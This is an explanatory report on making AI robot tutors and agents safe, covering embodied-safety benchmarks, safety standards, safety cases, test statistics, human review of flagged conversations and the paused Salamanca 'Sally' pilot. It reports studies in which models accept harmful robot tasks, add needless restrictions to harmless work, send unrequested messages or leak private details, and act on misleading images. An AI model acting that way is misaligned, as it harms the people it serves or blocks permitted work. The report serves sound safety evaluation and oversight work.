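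*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark to measure semantic safety. The questions draw on hospital injury reports and on pictures of homes and offices to which the researchers added hazards. In one, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the rubbish. Gemini 1.5 Pro's classifications of instructions as undesirable or not matched those of human judges 83.6 per cent of the time.

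Giving the model a written list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution, raised agreement to 87.7 per cent. The rules made a much bigger difference when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. Agreement was then 33.6 per cent without rules and 80.9 per cent with them, though the two versions answered slightly different questions. This list was about 300,000 characters long, which is too long for a school to review and slows the robot's answers.

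In ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues tested separately whether models recognise a danger and whether they know what to do about it. The pill case is one of its 319 written scenarios, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The three leading models of 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of scenarios on average, but even the best judged the effect of an action correctly in only 74 per cent. They also did worse with video than with text, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. A robot in a classroom has to work from what its camera sees, so the scores on written scenarios overstate how well it would do.

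People may also ask a robot to do harm. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable for a robot. HuggingChat accepted 10, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. The answers depended heavily on the wording. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

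The same study found that a robot could do harm with its facial expressions. The researchers asked two language models which expression a robot should show to different people. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people, and Mistral 7B chose disgust for Muslim and Jewish people. A robot like Ameca could show such an expression in front of a class. The researchers tested the right things, but they used text tests on models from 2023 or earlier and gave each chatbot each harmful task only once under each set of instructions, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

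Current models rarely agree to plainly harmful requests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that household agents in a 2024 benchmark refused only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. In a newer test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 never chose to go ahead with a harmful goal and GPT-6 Astra did so in at most about 1 per cent of cases. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show exactly how much models have improved. Current models also don't always refuse. In *Inspect Robots*, four of six refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll.

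Carrying out a legitimate task safely is now the harder problem. Cui and colleagues tested models on generated scenes, such as a robot about to pass someone a knife with the blade pointing at them. The model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In longer sequences, it could also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. It then had to name the risk and propose a sound next step.

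Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, chose the right kind of response in 72.6 per cent of single scenes. In 69.6 per cent it also named the risk correctly, and in 56.1 per cent it got everything right. Its most common failure was choosing the wrong kind of response, which happened in about 27 per cent of scenes. In another 13.5 per cent, it got both the response and the risk right but then handled the situation badly.

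A robot can also be too cautious. Opus 5.5 put unnecessary restrictions on 49 per cent of the single scenes in which the robot could have gone ahead without them. Sermanet and colleagues met the same problem when their system refused to let someone cut a banana because it was a "fragile item". A tutor that intervenes whenever scissors are used will annoy its teacher, who may then switch the safeguards off.

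Several groups have therefore proposed checking the model's decisions with a second system. Sermanet and colleagues describe a separate "safety brain" that would examine each command before the body carried it out. They tested the idea, without building the full system, on commands from seven driving situations in which an attacker had tricked the main model. With suitable instructions, the check caught all the dangerous commands, but seven situations are too few to establish how reliable it is.

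Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *LEASH* and tested their checks on physical robots. Their examples of harm include Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water. The system has a planner and three checkpoints that all apply the same safety policy, and it reduced harm with all six current models they tested. However, a danger missing from that policy can pass all three checkpoints.

For a tutor, it is simpler to limit what the robot can reach. If the medicine is in a locked cupboard and only the school nurse has the key, the robot can't hand it to the wrong child.

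### What the safety standards leave out

As of late 2026, no safety standard fits a robot tutor well. The nearest is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers robots that do tasks for people around the home, help people move, or carry them, and it addresses hazards such as collisions, hot surfaces and instability. Its servant robot category includes machines that travel around and exchange information with people, so a mobile tutor might qualify, but a fixed one like Ameca would not. The standard also excludes toys. ISO's revision extends it to service robots more generally, which should close some of these gaps. The 2014 edition predates robots driven by language models and has no test of whether a robot gives the right object to the right person.

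ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance to stay upright. It should address how to stop a robot that falls over when it loses power. However, its planned scope is industrial robots, whose makers can assume trained adult workers and marked-off areas. Meeting the standard would therefore not show that a walking robot is safe around children in a school.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers will have to protect safety-related software against tampering and consider the stress that working close to a machine can cause. An outside body must assess certain machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour learned from data. Makers can probably avoid that assessment if the language model only decides what the robot does and a simple controller with fixed rules handles safety, which gives them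 a good reason to use such a controller. No outside body would then have to check the model's judgement about pills or knives, although the maker's own risk assessment should cover them.

The regulation also doesn't apply to robots that were on the EU market before that date, so a school could keep using one for years. If it injured a pupil, the family would have to rely on product liability law.

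In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced its newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which could fill part of the gap. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, objects that passing such a test doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, because the same model could control a 2 kg desk robot in one school and a 60 kg humanoid in another.

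## How can safety be tested before use and watched afterwards?

A school has to decide whether a particular robot is safe to use in a particular room, and a benchmark score describes only the robot's model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to write down what could go wrong, what prevents it, and the evidence that the prevention works.

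A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case was full of errors, partly because most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe. A useful safety case therefore includes any remaining doubts, and someone who gains nothing from its approval should review it.

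### A safety case for a homework tutor

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe, claims that it is safe only under stated constraints, and claims that it is safe because its designers restricted its abilities. "The tutor is safe" is too broad to test. A school can check constraints and restricted abilities much more easily, so a good safety claim for a homework tutor should rely on them.

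A safety claim might be that a small desktop robot, running one named version of its software, causes on average less than one severe harm a year. Severe harm could mean an injury that needs treatment, a reply that encourages self-harm, or a pupil's report of danger that doesn't reach an adult in time. The permitted use is mathematics homework for pupils aged 11 to 14, in a study room with a trained adult on duty. The robot can turn its head but has no arms or legs, and its camera captures only the worksheet.

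| Hazard | Protection | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics | Answers based on exercises a teacher has checked | Tests on the school's own exercises | Questions from outside those exercises |
| Answers that replace effort | Hints until the pupil has tried | Marks on tests without the tutor | Pupils may use another chatbot at home |
| A pupil in danger confides in the robot | Alert to a named adult and a deputy | Staged disclosures and timed drills | Vague hints spread over several weeks |
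| Leaked conversations | Early deletion and few suppliers | Outside inspection of robot and servers | A supplier may change its practices |
| Pinched fingers | Covered joints and a weak motor | Force measurements | Covers wear out |
| Dependence | One subject and fixed hours | Interviews, and records of contact with teachers | May appear only after the trial ends |

Each row needs its own argument. When a pupil in danger confides in the robot, the software has to recognise the disclosure, the alert has to reach a phone, and an adult has to come in time. If these steps succeed independently 98, 99 and 95 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 92 per cent of the time. Adding a deputy who is as reliable as the first adult raises the last step to 99.75 per cent and the overall rate to about 97 per cent. Without the deputy, a language model that recognised every disclosure would raise the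 overall rate to only 94 per cent, so the school should add a deputy to its staff rota before trying to improve the model.

A supplier might instead argue that the robot is no worse than the existing homework club, another kind of argument that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists. The school would then need to know how often pupils come to harm in the existing club, which few schools have measured.

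For a mentor, the claim has to cover the whole relationship, not just one conversation. A school might claim that pupils who use the mentor for a year still take as many problems to friends, family and teachers as similar pupils who don't. It might also claim that the mentor judges a quarrel the same way whichever side describes it. The school can't restrict pupils' conversations with the mentor to a syllabus. The evidence would have to include a comparison group and a full year of use.

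A firm might claim that its AI financial consultant recommends suitable products to specified kinds of client, ranks funds the same way whether or not they pay commission, and can't transfer more than £500 a month without separate approval. The transfer limit is the easiest part to prove, because the bank's software can enforce it whatever the model does. Suitability is much harder to prove. The effects of bad advice may not show for decades, so experts have to review the advice when the agent gives it.

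According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also expects the firms it regulates to be able to show how much autonomy their AI systems have, what risks the systems create, and which controls would manage those risks in normal conditions and under stress.

### How much testing would show that severe harm is rare?

Less than one severe harm a year is a demanding target for a busy tutor. If 500 pupils each have 20 short conversations with it in each of 36 school weeks, the total is:

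500 × 20 × 36 = 360,000 conversations a year

The rate of severe failure therefore has to stay below 1 in 360,000. Even at that rate, the school would average one severe failure a year. Some years would have none and others two or more, so the chance of at least one in any given year would be 63 per cent.

To find out how much testing this takes, let *p* be the chance that a conversation fails severely. The chance that *n* independent conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p* if a tutor failing at that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing every test:

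e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 360,000, testers need about 1.08 million conversations without a severe failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 1.71 million in total to reach the same confidence.

The school's own pupils would take three years to hold 1.08 million conversations. Simulated pupils could do it much faster, but human reviewers would need 54,000 hours to check the results at three minutes per conversation, so a second language model would have to do most of the grading. If that model misses one severe failure in five, the test has to grow to 1.35 million conversations to compensate.

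Testing mainly dangerous situations avoids most of this work. Suppose pupils disclose that they are in danger in 1 conversation in 5,000, or 72 times a year. To keep mishandled disclosures below one a year, the tutor must fail in fewer than 1 in 72 of them. Testing it on 216 varied, realistic disclosures without a failure would show this, and a school could manage that many. But the figure of 72 is a guess until the school has data, and the tests provide no evidence about dangers that nobody thought to include.

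The rule of three also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. A tester who writes 1,000 scripts and runs each 1,080 times gets 1.08 million conversations but only 1,000 situations. If the tutor passes them all, the test shows only that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 situations of that kind. Simulated pupils may also be easier to understand than real ones, who mumble, break off, or say something shocking as a joke. Rueß warned that embodied systems may behave unexpectedly when developers move them from virtual training into the physical world.

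A school's test of an AI tutor covers one version of the model with one set of instructions, so the result may no longer hold if either changes. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that some respondents complained that suppliers continuously update large models without customers being able to see the changes. A school can insist on a fixed version and advance notice of updates, then repeat the most important tests after every change. But it can't refuse updates for long, because some of them fix security faults.

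Harms that take months to develop need to be counted by person rather than by conversation. If 500 pupils use a mentor for a year and none becomes seriously dependent on it, the rule of three shows only that the yearly rate is below 3 in 500. To show that it is below 1 in 500, researchers would have to follow 1,500 pupils for a year without finding a case. More conversations with the same pupils would add little, because dependence develops over many conversations.

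### What do current tests measure?

An agent can pass many safety tests by refusing to do anything. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures usefulness and safety together. The agent runs errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics, restaurants and other businesses with their own websites, inboxes and phone lines, and a simulated user answers its questions. Software checks what the agent actually bought, booked or sent, and two language models grade what the software can't check.

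The test includes traps, each with a matched control in which acting is correct. In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft message but hasn't agreed to send it, so the agent should ask first. The simulated user refuses permission in the trap but gives it in the control, where the agent must send the message. Other traps test whether the agent repeats a private detail, such as a relative's diagnosis, in an email that outsiders can read. In the control, the recipient needs that detail, so an agent that leaves out all private details also fails.

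The researchers work for Wajo, a company that sells a personal assistant called Fo. They compared Fo with three language models that had only basic instructions, with a version of Fo without its guardrails (the automatic checks on what it sends), and with OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant.

| System | Errands completed | Traps without a violation | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with basic instructions | 50–64% | 59–75% | 94–95% |
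| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |

Fo had most of its advantage over the models with basic instructions even without the guardrails. They all had the same tools, so this advantage came mainly from the instructions and know-how that Wajo had added. With the guardrails on, Fo drafted much the same unrequested emails, but software held them until the user had decided. In situations that no guardrail covered, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, Fo went ahead as readily as it did without guardrails. So a buyer needs to test the whole product and ask which situations its guardrails don't cover.

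Olieslagers and colleagues were testing their own company's product, which is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the test. OpenClaw also had fewer tools than Fo, so differences in judgement don't explain the whole gap between them. The simulated user got 11 per cent of its decisions wrong, though the researchers excluded the 32 runs in which a mistake changed the grade. They have not measured how closely the grading model's results match those of human graders, or how often such violations happen to real users.

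The researchers read through the violations by hand and found no clear harm in Fo's 172 trap runs. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of clear harm below about 1 in 57 if the runs were independent. They weren't, because the researchers ran each trap three times, so the upper limit is probably higher.

The matched controls would work well for testing a tutor. One simulated pupil could say that she wants to die, and another that she nearly died of embarrassment in assembly. The test would reveal whether the tutor is too cautious and calls an adult both times, or is dangerous and continues the lesson both times.

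An agent with a camera also needs tests with misleading pictures. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (Vera, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) tested five simulated characters as they followed hour-by-hour plans for an evening out, drawn from a set of 1,000 that paired each activity with a photograph. The plans included dangerous activities, such as jumping from a roof into a swimming pool. Every 50 steps, the model controlling a character reviewed the plan and could replace an activity, and another model judged whether the replacement was safe.

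Claude made 75 per cent of the unsafe plans safe, Qwen-VL 58 per cent and GPT-4o mini 55 per cent. Claude's rate rose to 98 per cent when the danger was fire or heat, while GPT-4o mini's fell to 20 per cent when a scene combined several risks. The agents accepted 45 per cent of unsafe actions when the picture was misleading. An AI tutor could make the same mistake if a pupil described taking pills while the camera showed only a page of algebra.

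These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Most of the pictures came from a stock-photo library and the judge was a model, so the scores are only a rough guide even to the models that Vera and colleagues tested. Their characters also planned their own evenings, while a tutor has to respond to another person's plans. Neither simulation followed a real person for months, and neither did the physical safety tests of robots.

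Live trials come closer to real use. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, financial firms try out AI systems with help from the regulator and Advai, an AI testing company. The first group had seven members, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and according to the FCA its projects included AI for financial advice and for helping people resolve debts. In the spring, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Some are testing support for investment decisions, credit score insights and payments made by agents. The group's tests began in April 2026 and finish at the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

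The programme's main advantage is that it involves real customers, who behave in ways that simulated users don't. The FCA consulted on the idea before the programme began, and respondents broadly welcomed it but raised doubts. Some noted that a model can behave very differently in live use than in earlier tests, and that rare events with severe consequences are difficult to test for. Others asked whether firms should require 90 or 95 per cent accuracy, and whether an AI that only matches human performance is ready for use.

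The evaluation is unlikely to settle these questions. Fifteen firms that applied to take part can't represent the whole market, and nine months is too short to find out whether pension advice was good. The FCA would help most by publishing how many conversations each firm tested, how many failures it found, and how serious they were.

### Can human reviewers catch the rest?

Engineers often rely on people as the last safeguard. Rueß notes that aircraft autopilots are designed to hand control back to a human when they fail. People who supervise an AI tutor instead have to find a few bad conversations among hundreds of thousands.

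If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the school will have 36 harmful conversations a year. Most would not be severe, and might involve a cruel remark or a worry that the tutor brushed aside. Suppose the school adds a filter that scans conversations and flags suspicious ones. It catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
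|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 3,600 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 356,364 |

At three minutes per flagged conversation, review takes about 180 hours a year, or five hours in each school week. A more sensitive filter that caught 97 per cent of cases, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would find two or three more cases, but review would take about 900 hours a year.

The larger difficulty is keeping reviewers attentive. Only about 1 flagged conversation in 110 is harmful, so a reviewer can expect to find just one every five hours. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did. If the school's reviewers missed 30 per cent of the harmful conversations in their queue, they would find about 23 of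 the year's 36.

People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. A reviewer may similarly assume that a conversation is fine because the filter hasn't flagged it.

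Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

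Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings. Many of those warnings were probably unhelpful, but a doctor who dismisses most of them can easily dismiss an important one.

None of these experiments involved reviewing conversations with a tutor, so the losses there may be larger or smaller. But the experiments do show that putting a person in the process isn't enough. The FCA took a similar view of financial firms in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the regulator wants firms to maintain meaningful human oversight rather than treat it as a formality.

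School staff could review only the conversations that the filter flags, audit a random sample, or approve each reply before the pupil sees it, as supervisors did in the LearnLM trial. The table assumes five replies per conversation, 20 seconds to approve each reply, and an audit of 1 conversation in 100.

| | Approval before sending | Review of flagged cases | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time a year | 10,000 hours | 180 hours | 180 hours |
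| Harmful conversations that staff see | All 36 | About 32 | Usually none |
| When staff see them | Before the pupil does | Minutes or days afterwards | Days afterwards |
| Main weakness | Slow, and approval becomes a habit | Misses what the filter misses | Rarely includes a rare harm |

Approving everything would take seven or eight full-time staff during term, which defeats the purpose of an automated tutor. Approval makes more sense for a few serious actions, such as a large transfer by a financial agent. Fo's guardrails work roughly this way, with software selecting the risky messages and the user approving only those. This meant more interruptions, as Fo's simulated user had to reply 0.82 times per run on the trust tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the models with basic instructions.

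Reviewing flagged cases suits dangers that a filter can recognise, provided that urgent alerts go straight to someone's phone. The filter also needs testing. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable to flag people who may need a human adviser. The regulator counted this as good practice, but it also warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without proper tests and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

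A random audit is almost useless for finding the 36 harmful conversations, because a sample of 3,600 will contain 0.36 of them on average, but it measures common faults well. If the tutor makes a mathematical mistake in 2 per cent of conversations, the audit will put the rate at between about 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. It can also reveal kinds of fault that the filter was not designed to detect.

Schools can also measure their reviewers' attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A school could add 50 invented harmful conversations a year to the review queue and tell reviewers which ones were invented after they have made each decision. If reviewers missed 15, the school would know that its safety case relied on people who overlooked nearly a third of harmful conversations. The additions would also make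 harmful conversations less rare in the queue, which may itself improve attention.

### Staged release, incident reports and withdrawal

If tests can't prove that a tutor is safe enough, the school could start with a few pupils under close supervision and expand only if the results are good.

| Stage | Conversations | Rate that no severe failures would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pupils for 6 weeks, with an adult at each table | 2,400 | Above 1 in 800 |
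| 100 pupils for 12 weeks, with a filter and staff on call | 24,000 | Above 1 in 8,000 |
| 500 pupils for a school year | 360,000 | Above 1 in 120,000 |

No stage comes close to proving a severe failure rate below 1 in 360,000, but the early ones can reveal a bad tutor before it does much harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the first stage would have a 91 per cent chance of exposing at least one severe failure, with adults close by. The same tutor used across the whole school would cause about ten severe failures a week. Close supervision can also hide problems, since pupils may not confide in a robot while an adult is listening, so the second stage must test the alert system again with less supervision.

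Schools could learn much faster by sharing results. Thirty schools of this size using the same version would hold 1.08 million conversations in less than four weeks. But sharing a version would expose 15,000 pupils to any fault in it, so the schools would need a quick way to warn one another.

Reports should include near-misses, which are failures that a safeguard or luck stopped before they did harm. Examples are a dangerous reply that the filter blocked, an alert that took twelve minutes to reach anyone, and a payment to a fraudster that the spending limit blocked. If a filter blocks nine dangerous replies for every one that gets through, the school has nine chances to discover a new fault before a pupil is harmed. American aviation has collected such reports since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details so that pilots can admit mistakes without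 fear of punishment.

The FCA already requires British financial firms to report major incidents, and it plans to extend this duty to serious AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The same article summarises a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England that suggests why this is needed. Of 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, though only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Controls on data risks before release were more common than monitoring afterwards. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81 per cent relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances.

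A useful report has to include the versions of the model and its instructions, what the microphone picked up, what the robot did, and how quickly people responded. Recording all this conflicts with privacy, but if a robot records nothing, as Altus said of its Amecas, investigators have only the memories of the people in the room. As a compromise, the robot could continually overwrite a short recording and save it only when an alert goes off or a member of staff presses a button. Such recordings would still miss harms that develop slowly, so pupils who use a robot mentor would also need to be interviewed regularly.

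The school should write its withdrawal rule before the first lesson, because agreeing on one will be harder after it has spent $500,000 on robots and announced them to parents. After one severe failure, the school should switch off every robot with that software the same day and keep them off until somebody has found the cause. If the school fails an alert drill, it should suspend use until it passes a new one. If the model changes, the tutor should go back to an earlier stage. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents, and a permission that lapses when the software changes would be one way to provide it.

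Common faults need a numerical limit, since even a good tutor makes some mistakes. Suppose staff audit 100 conversations a week, the usual error rate is 2 per cent, and they suspend the tutor if they find seven or more errors in one week. A tutor with the usual error rate would be suspended by chance only about once in seven school years. If an update raised the error rate to 8 per cent, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of suspension in the first week.

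Switching an agent off can itself cause harm, so a shutdown plan has to cover what happens next. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists decommissioning among the stages of an AI system's life that firms have to govern. A homework tutor is easy to replace with worksheets and a teacher. A mentor's pupils need to hear from a person they already know, who can take over any conversation that was worrying staff. A financial agent should stop making new investments immediately, but if it also stops paying the client's rent, she could fall into arrears.

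## What oversight does each role need, and who answers for harm?

A withdrawal rule works only if somebody has the authority to enforce it, and a client who has suffered a loss needs somebody to compensate them. The law settles most of these responsibilities for human teachers and financial advisers before they start work, but very few for mentors.

| | Teacher | Mentor | Financial adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
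| Entry | Usually a degree, training, a certificate and a criminal-record check | Usually nothing, though a school or charity may check volunteers | An exam, and an employer or regulator that accepts the person as fit for the job |
| Main duties | Keep pupils safe, teach the curriculum, report suspected abuse | Avoid careless harm, follow the rules of any mentoring programme | Give suitable advice and put the client's interest first |
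| Supervision | Head teacher, inspectors, the state | A programme coordinator, if there is one | The firm's compliance staff and a financial regulator |
| Compensation | The school or its insurer, mainly for injuries | Rarely anyone | The firm, and in Britain an ombudsman can order it to pay |

This is the usual position in Britain and the United States, though many private schools can hire teachers who have no certificate. Compensation for poor teaching is also rare. In *Donohue v. Copiague* (1979), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a high-school graduate who said he couldn't read well enough to fill in a job application, because the judges did not want courts to second-guess how schools teach. Pupils can sue over a physical injury in class but usually not over a failure to learn, and a robot tutor would not change that.

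No authority decides who may be a mentor, probably because people have seldom needed one. A mentor is often a relative, a coach or an older colleague whom others already know, and a bad one misleads only a few people. A machine mentor can give the same bad advice to a million teenagers, so the lack of an authority is much harder to defend.

A robot can't lose its livelihood or pay damages, so any duty has to fall on the company that makes it or the organisation that uses it. Financial law can impose such a duty on a firm because it already licenses firms as well as people. Education law mostly licenses people and lets schools choose their own equipment, and so far it has treated robot tutors as equipment.

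### The robot in Salamanca

Salamanca, a small city in western New York, lies entirely within a reservation of the Seneca Nation. Its school district has about 1,300 pupils, 79 per cent of them economically disadvantaged, according to *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026). In June 2026 the school board agreed to buy a humanoid robot called Sally from Realbotix for $57,590. Realbotix lists that model from $95,000, and its chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, said the district received a discount. The $57,590 also covered an avatar of Sally that pupils could use on laptops.

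The partnership began when a former colleague of the superintendent, Mark Beehler, met an investor at a dinner. The robot, Sally, would start in the high school's AI and robotics courses, and MeriTalk SLG reported plans to extend the pilot to about 500 pupils in the autumn. No outside body had to approve the robot before it was used with pupils.

Accounts of Sally's job differed. The district told the state that the robot would not deliver classroom instruction, but a presentation to the school board had called it a "tutoring platform". The Los Angeles Times' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* reports that the pilot also included tutoring at home. In Beehler's own example, a pupil asks Sally to explain what an Arduino board (a small programmable circuit board) is, which most people would call asking it to teach.

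The accounts of the data are just as hard to reconcile. The district said Sally would collect no personal information, record no audio or video, and send nothing to Realbotix. But Kiguel told Manno that each pupil would give an identification code so that the robot could look up their learning data and offer to continue yesterday's conversation. Both statements can be true only if the system kept something other than recordings, such as text, and the district did not count a file under a pupil's code as personal information. Realbotix later said any information linked to a student would stay encrypted and under the district's control, which implies that such information would exist.

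Beehler also described a closed system with no internet connection. But pupils were to use the avatar after school hours, and the software was to alert administrators if a pupil mentioned suicide or self-harm. Both functions need some kind of network, and an inspector would want to know who else could access it.

Some of the planned safeguards were sensible. Sally would use only material the district had approved, and would guide pupils through problems without completing them. Realbotix had trained Sally to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. In a demonstration, Kiguel told the avatar that he wanted revenge on a bully, and it advised him to tell a trusted adult right away. The advice was good, but one demonstration by the seller is weak evidence. The district planned to judge the pilot mainly by the opinions of pupils and teachers, which would not have shown whether anyone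 learned more.

Manno's report appeared on 14 July and set off a dispute well beyond the city. On 24 July the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to Beehler that her department remained concerned about the effect of a humanoid robot on a high-school classroom. Hours later, the district put the pilot on hold (Manno, 2026, *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*). The district said it would work with the state on stronger privacy agreements and consult the community.

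Three days later the state's main teachers' union, New York State United Teachers, asked for "clear, enforceable statewide guardrails" (Gould, 2026, *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*). Its president, Melinda Person, said the robot was stopped by a news story, alarmed parents and teachers, and Rosa's letter, and "not any law or policy of this state, because none exists" (Post-Journal, 2026, *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot*).

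Person was right that no New York law dealt with robot teachers. But state law does require schools to have privacy agreements with suppliers that handle pupils' data, which gave Rosa's department some leverage. This requirement also shifted attention away from Rosa's worry about what a human-like machine might do to teenagers. The district paused the pilot to improve its data contracts, so the pilot could resume with better contracts even if no one had addressed her worry.

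The union also objected that Realbotix has a sister company with a stake in RealDoll, which makes sex dolls. Realbotix replied that the two businesses share no staff, premises or products, and that Sally was a new machine built for education. The corporate link is poor evidence of how well Sally would teach. Realbotix's own aims are more relevant, because a school tutor needs clearer boundaries than a companion robot. The company is best known for companion robots meant to relieve loneliness, and Kiguel has said he wants its machines to be "indistinguishable from humans".

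Beehler defended the purchase mainly as a way to give isolated pupils a fair chance. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that most of them have to travel one or two hours to see new technology. He denied that a robot could replace a teacher, and argued that schools should teach pupils to use AI properly because they get around most bans. The local state senator, George Borrello, added that the pilot would offer tutoring to families who couldn't pay for it.

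These are good reasons to have a robot in a robotics course, where pupils can learn how it works and how to repair it, but weaker reasons to let it tutor. The laptop avatar could answer the same questions without a physical robot, and a family that can't afford a tutor has the most to lose if the free one doesn't work.

There appears to be no public announcement that the pilot has restarted or that the district has cancelled it for good. In December, WXXI News' *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2026) described the plan as halted. In October, Realbotix (2026) began taking $199 deposits from the public for Echo, a line of robots for companionship, education and wellness. A tabletop model costs $11,950 and a full-body model costs $59,950. Parents will not need a school board's vote or a commissioner's approval to buy one. Buyers can add a vision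 system that recognises faces and emotional cues, features that Sally would not have had. The first deliveries are due in the second half of 2027.

### Would New York's bills have stopped Sally?

Within days of the pause, Democratic legislators introduced two rival bans. Senator Shelley Mayer argued that pupils should form relationships with qualified staff rather than machines that mimic empathy, according to the Post-Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026). Her bill would make every school district and charter school adopt a policy barring AI humanoid robots from instruction. The policy would cover Sally's explanation of an Arduino board, as well as one-to-one tutoring, marking and "educational support".

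The bill's details don't match its purpose very well. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10671* (2026) mentions avatars in its title, but its ban covers only physical devices, so Salamanca's pupils could have kept the avatar on their laptops, with the same face, voice and answers. The bill also counts a machine as humanoid if its maker designed or marketed it to simulate a human appearance, movement, voice or social interaction. The ban might therefore cover a small desktop robot that helps with fractions in a human-sounding voice, though the robot poses little physical danger and nobody would mistake it for a person.

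Assemblywoman Yudelka Tapia's bill goes further. According to its text on the New York State Senate website, it would forbid schools, including private ones, to buy or use a humanoid robot in any instructional setting. It would also bar the robot from answering instructional questions or supervising pupils. The Post-Journal reports an exception for technical courses such as robotics and artificial intelligence. Sally was meant for those courses, so the district might have been able to keep it as an object of study but not as a tutor. Mayer's bill would probably have had the same effect, because it bans only instructional uses and leaves other uses to each district's policy.

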